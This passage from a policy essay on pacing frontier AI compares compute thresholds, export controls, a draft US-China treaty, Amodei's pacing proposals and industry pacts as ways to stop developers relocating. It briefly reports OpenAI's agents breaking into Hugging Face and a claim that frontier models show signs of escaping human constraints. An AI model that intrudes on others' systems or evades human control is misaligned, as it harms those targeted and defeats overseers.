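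A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would soon cover many more companies, including some whose models were well behind the frontier. The regulator could also measure something closer to capability. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers pace themselves by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Better algorithms alone would not make a limit on loss outdated. But pretraining loss does not measure what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning, such as writing code and solving science problems. A cloud company would also need access to a customer's model to measure its loss, whereas it can count the customer's operations from outside.

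### Research and large-scale use still need vast compute

However, a final training run uses only a small part of a leading developer's computing power. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If a run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, as SB 1047 assumed, it would account for only 0.25% of a year's spending at that rate. Most of the rest presumably goes to experiments and serving customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

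Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, shows why experiments matter, using a simple model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a relocated developer kept all its researchers but lost half its research compute, it would progress at about 73% of its former speed. With a tenth of the compute, that would drop to about 35%. The loss would be greater if AI agents did much of the research, because they run on chips too. In the extreme case where agents did all of it, a developer with a tenth of the compute would also have a tenth of the labour, and would progress at 10% of its former speed.

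Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's statement is compatible with its strongest models having used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of the year's best models, took 3 × 10^26, and that improvements since then would let a developer match it today with a third as many. That would still be 10^26 operations.

If the danger always comes from the most advanced model, compute controls should keep working for some time, because staying at the frontier takes enormous numbers of experiments. But if a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice make a pathogen, a developer can wait until reaching that level takes little compute. The controls would then only delay the developer, perhaps by a year or two for each tenfold reduction in the compute it can get. The need for chips to run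 many copies of a model does less to limit misuse, since one attacker needs only enough chips to run one copy.

### Who could use this lever

California could do little to control chips, because the federal government issues export licences and a state that tried to block chip sales to Canada would be interfering with foreign commerce. California could regulate data centres within its borders, and SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters check whether customers planned to train a covered model. A developer could avoid a check limited to Californian sites by renting chips in Arizona.

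The EU has more power, though it is awkward to use. It could require cloud companies operating in Europe to check their customers, and the Netherlands controls exports of ASML's machines, the most important in the supply chain. But national governments decide on export licences, so Brussels would need Dutch cooperation. A second difficulty is that a developer leaving Europe would most likely go to the United States. To put pressure on it there, the Dutch would have to refuse machines to factories in the United States, which could respond by withholding the American parts that ASML needs. Britain, where ControlAI's bill is before Parliament, has the same problem and no equivalent of ASML.

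The United States is the only country that could deny advanced chips to a developer almost anywhere. It would still need cooperation from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, because the more widely Washington used its controls, the more attractive a supply chain without American technology would become. China would be the main exception, because it makes its own AI chips and can retaliate. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* describes how Washington suspended one export control for a year from November 2025 in exchange for China suspending new restrictions on rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need. Washington could trade away a safety control on chips in the same way.

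## International agreement

China makes its own AI chips, so it could host a developer that the United States and its allies refused to supply. Preventing this would require an agreement that China joins. Such an agreement would also reduce substitution, because Chinese developers would face the same limits as American ones.

### Leaving developers nowhere to go

An agreement can stop relocation only if it covers every country with enough chips and skilled people to train a frontier model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate how quickly other developers would catch up under a narrower halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. If the United States paused alone, they expect the nearest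 Chinese company to catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together while everyone else continued, they expect the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Refusing to sign becomes more profitable as more countries join, because the remaining outsiders can attract every developer that wants to avoid the rule. A country with cheap electricity and no AI industry would give up little by refusing. Members therefore have to penalize countries that refuse, for example by withholding chips, and offer benefits to countries that join.

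They also have to catch each other cheating. Suppose a government gains G if it secretly breaks the agreement and gets away with it, and loses P if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability p. Cheating doesn't pay if:

p > G / (G + P)

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, inspectors need just over a 50% chance of catching a violation to deter it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, they need a chance above 90%. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting military dominance would see a very large gain in cheating, so inspectors would have to be almost certain to catch it before it finished the system.

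### A draft led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty, with their best guesses for the numbers. The United States and China would lead a coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits.

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
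| New training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed methods |
| New training run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

These caps are very low. The ban starts at a tenth of the compute at which ControlAI's proposal would require a training licence. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the cap, so people could keep using it but nobody could train another model on that scale.

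The limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is meant to make secret training too slow to be worth trying. 16 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They could pass the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in less than three weeks, so the draft does less to prevent small secret runs.

To enforce the limit, members would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the large clusters until tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips was good enough to replace inspections.

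A cap on compute alone would not limit AI capabilities for long, because algorithms improve. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today could fit under the 10^24 cap in roughly two and a half to four years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances general AI or would undermine verification, while allowing work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could track them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence. The research ban is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because a researcher can work out a better training method without using much electricity, although testing it at scale would still take chips.

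The draft resembles a bounded-operation rule in its burden of proof, because it assumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are building. But inspectors can check compliance with the draft's limits by counting chips and operations, without judging what a model might do. A treaty based on safety cases would require American officials to accept Chinese arguments about Chinese models, and Chinese officials to accept American arguments about American ones, which seems a lot to ask of two governments that don't trust each other.

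### Countries that stay out

A developer that moved to a non-member country would find it hard to get chips. Under the draft, only members may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Members would enforce this with export controls, then diplomacy and sanctions. If a country still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" that work. Members would have to help with reasonable measures of this kind, or at least not obstruct them. Countries that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

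Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special arrangement, because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that international inspectors already visit Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States, even though Taiwan is not a party to the main nuclear treaty.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities and America's lead, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They accept that governments could misuse the powers to track chips and researchers, but think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. They say the political will doesn't exist yet, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

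When they published the draft in November 2025, they believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. But it concentrates on training, and they warn that once somebody has trained an AI that can substantially automate AI research, governments would also need to control how people run models. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was the main reason for a drastic speed-up. If he is right, a treaty signed now would need more intrusive controls than the draft contains.

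### How inspectors caught North Korea

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, has 191 parties. Those without nuclear weapons have to declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted IAEA inspectors in 1992. It told them that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but particles they wiped from surfaces at its Yongbyon site showed that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to them. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the treaty. It left in 2003, after years of negotiations, and tested a bomb in 2006.

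To detect the violation, the inspectors needed a declaration they could test, physical evidence that was hard to fake, intelligence from another country and the right to ask about undeclared sites. The violation continued even after they detected it.

An AI agreement could copy most of these arrangements, but the physical evidence would be harder to get. Plutonium leaves particles behind, whereas an ordinary chip keeps no lasting record of what it computed. From a satellite, a data centre training a forbidden model also looks much like one serving an approved model. Inspectors would have to monitor the chips during the training run.

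Other countries would also have much less time to respond than they had with North Korea. About 14 years passed between the discovery at Yongbyon and the country's first nuclear test. If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. Destroying existing chips and chip factories could give other countries a decade or more to respond, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could continue to use today's models.

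### Chinese regulators in *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI would rely more on national regulators, which it wants to have "adequate independence from political decision-making". The international phase of its plan adds a joint research project called GUARD.

A critic who examined the plan in light of Chinese politics doubts that China could supply such a regulator. Chinese agencies answer to the Communist Party and come under pressure from ministries, local governments and favoured companies. A regulator that overlooks one under-reported training run might eventually overlook a dangerous project. China's main AI regulators already enforce their rules in campaigns, which makes enforcement uneven.

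Local officials may also protect companies that bring them growth and prestige. During China's clean-air drive of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors, until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials. A local government could similarly hide violations by a successful AI company or data centre.

The critic doesn't conclude that China couldn't comply. China's civil nuclear regulators aren't independent of the Party either, yet they work with IAEA inspectors and have a good record. A treaty could similarly require technical competence and outside checks. The critic's objection is much weaker against the draft by Scher and colleagues, under which the United States and China would each verify compliance for themselves.

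Independence would not protect the agreement if China's leaders changed their minds, which becomes more likely as China learns to make better chips. The critic thinks *A Narrow Path* addresses this problem too late, because it does not deal with countries that break their commitments until its international phase. Losing access to foreign chips is a less serious threat to a country that can make its own. The United States could also withdraw, and it depends even less on foreign chip designers.

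### Amodei's plan to slow down within the lead

Amodei would start with domestic measures and ask much less of China. His September essay proposes three steps. First, frontier developers would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law made coordination difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

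Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes the condition that matters most for relocation, which is that American companies' slowdown would be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Their lead of three to nine months rules out a long unilateral halt. Amodei wants to protect the lead by denying China chips and chipmaking equipment and by cracking down on distillation.

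Shultz objects that this inflames relations with the country whose cooperation matters most, and that Amodei implies without evidence that Chinese developers don't care about losing control of AI. The complaint is fair as a criticism of tone, but Amodei's condition would still make sense if Chinese developers were as careful as American ones but did not also slow down.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for legislation. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei would now rather block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards than cap the compute used for research. The government could stop an internal training run as well as a release, which Parekh likens to a licence to train. This brings Amodei closer to ControlAI's licences, although he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible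 and undesirable". His approach is also harder to apply internationally, because a Chinese inspector could check a compute cap more easily than an American agency's judgement about a model's capabilities.

*Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and asked Congress to impose the same kind of delay on competitors. Lifland estimates that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. He is more positive about Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. If the wait covered every improvement from January 2027, he expects it would delay the full automation of AI research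 by about two months.

These measures should cause little relocation because they would delay development so briefly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and supports the three export-control bills that Amodei backs. A rule that halted general-purpose development for years would need Chinese cooperation, which Amodei leaves until last.

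### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

No government has proposed anything like the draft treaty. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) describes a promise of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. An agreement without the two leading countries can't do much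 about relocation, and this one requires so little that developers have very little reason to move to avoid it.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. But Trump has been willing to deal with China directly. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes the steps the White House took to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September. Trump might find a treaty that gave the United States a veto easier to accept than a UN regulator, though agreeing to a hotline is a much smaller concession than allowing inspectors into American data centres.

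China's signals are mixed as well. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as fearmongering. Yet in November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit China to inspections, but it weakens the claim that Chinese leaders would never take the risk seriously.

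### A pacing agreement among companies

On 3 September 2026, the sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for governments. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the developers negotiate the framework together, that third parties verify it, and that it last until progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race to build more capable systems.

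Senator Wiener was one of five signatories to a call for an industry-wide AI safety pact. The California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* links the proposal to a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to a new OpenAI model that had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. The lawmakers stressed that a pact among companies would not replace government action.

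A pact among AI companies could bind each company wherever it operated. If OpenAI promised to limit its training runs, moving them to Canada would not release it from the promise. Companies could also agree much faster than governments. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that developers increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary but that none can risk slowing down alone. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that workers at the leading companies, including chief executives, asked the United States in July to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

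Enforcement would be the weak point. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, arguing that bank supervisors matter only when the government can impose serious penalties. The lawmakers' framework has the same problem, since a company that broke its promise might lose little more than its reputation. Competitors that agree to restrict what they produce can also violate antitrust law. And unless Chinese developers joined the pact, they could still supply what its members had agreed to restrict. The lawmakers addressed "all frontier AI laboratories", but they have no influence over a company like Moonshot beyond its American business.

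### Should one country go first?

People who want an agreement with China disagree about whether the United States should restrict its own developers before or after the talks.

The case for waiting is that a country that has already stopped has less to offer. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI if China refuses to slow down too. Chip controls are an obvious way to do so, and Washington could offer to relax them in return for a verified slowdown. If Congress had already banned general-purpose AI development at home, China could keep working until the American lead disappeared.

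Lifland thinks pausing first would make an American offer of a joint slowdown believable. Chinese officials have reason to suspect that such offers are meant to preserve America's lead, especially when the same people ask for tighter chip controls. A pause that cost American companies billions of dollars would be harder to dismiss.

A complete halt could work as an opening offer for a few months, but not for the length of an ordinary arms negotiation. Scher and colleagues note that the START nuclear arms treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation. In the earlier illustration, a rival with a home-grown speed of 40% caught up with stopped American developers in less than five months. A pause with a published end date would send much of the same signal as an open-ended ban that Congress had to repeal, and would lose less bargaining power.

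*America First* questions whether the United States needs an agreement before it slows down. The essay says that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and that the argument for coordination assumes China would otherwise overtake the United States. How long the United States could slow down alone depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American ones, but it could hardly do so for the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

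Britain has no known frontier training to give up, so it would lose little bargaining power by passing ControlAI's bill, but doing so would also be a weak signal to the United States or China. The bill would probably be more useful as a legal text for other countries to copy.

### A rule that waits for others

A country could also pass a rule now that takes effect only when others match it. Similarly, the campaign group PauseAI, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten, is asking mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign.

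A conditional bounded-operation rule would need to specify at least which countries must act, what counts as an equivalent rule, who decides whether they have complied, and what happens if one of them later stops. For example, Congress could ban general-purpose models that lack a safety case, with the ban taking effect once inspectors confirmed an equivalent ban in China. Until then, American developers would have no new reason to leave. Afterwards, they could not avoid the ban by moving to China, and the two governments could jointly press other countries. If China withdrew, the American ban would be suspended after a fixed notice period.

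Whether an agreement takes effect depends heavily on which countries must join. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The Paris climate agreement needed 55 countries that produced 55% of the world's emissions, and it entered into force within a year. For AI, a similar threshold based on computing power would not be enough by itself, because the United States has so much more compute than China that it and its allies could meet a threshold of 80% while the most important rival stayed out. The law would have to name China, which would give Beijing a veto over when it took effect.

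Defining equivalence would be difficult too. China could argue that its existing security assessments for chatbots were enough. A common compute cap would avoid some of these arguments, though officials would have to keep lowering it.

The main drawback of a conditional rule is that it protects nobody until its condition is met. Passing one also requires no sacrifice, so it is a weaker signal than a pause, and every country can wait for another to act first. A legislature could reduce this problem by immediately requiring developers to admit evaluators, report incidents and register large clusters of chips. Companies are unlikely to relocate over such duties, and inspectors would need the records anyway. The ban on unbounded models would take effect once China had matched it.
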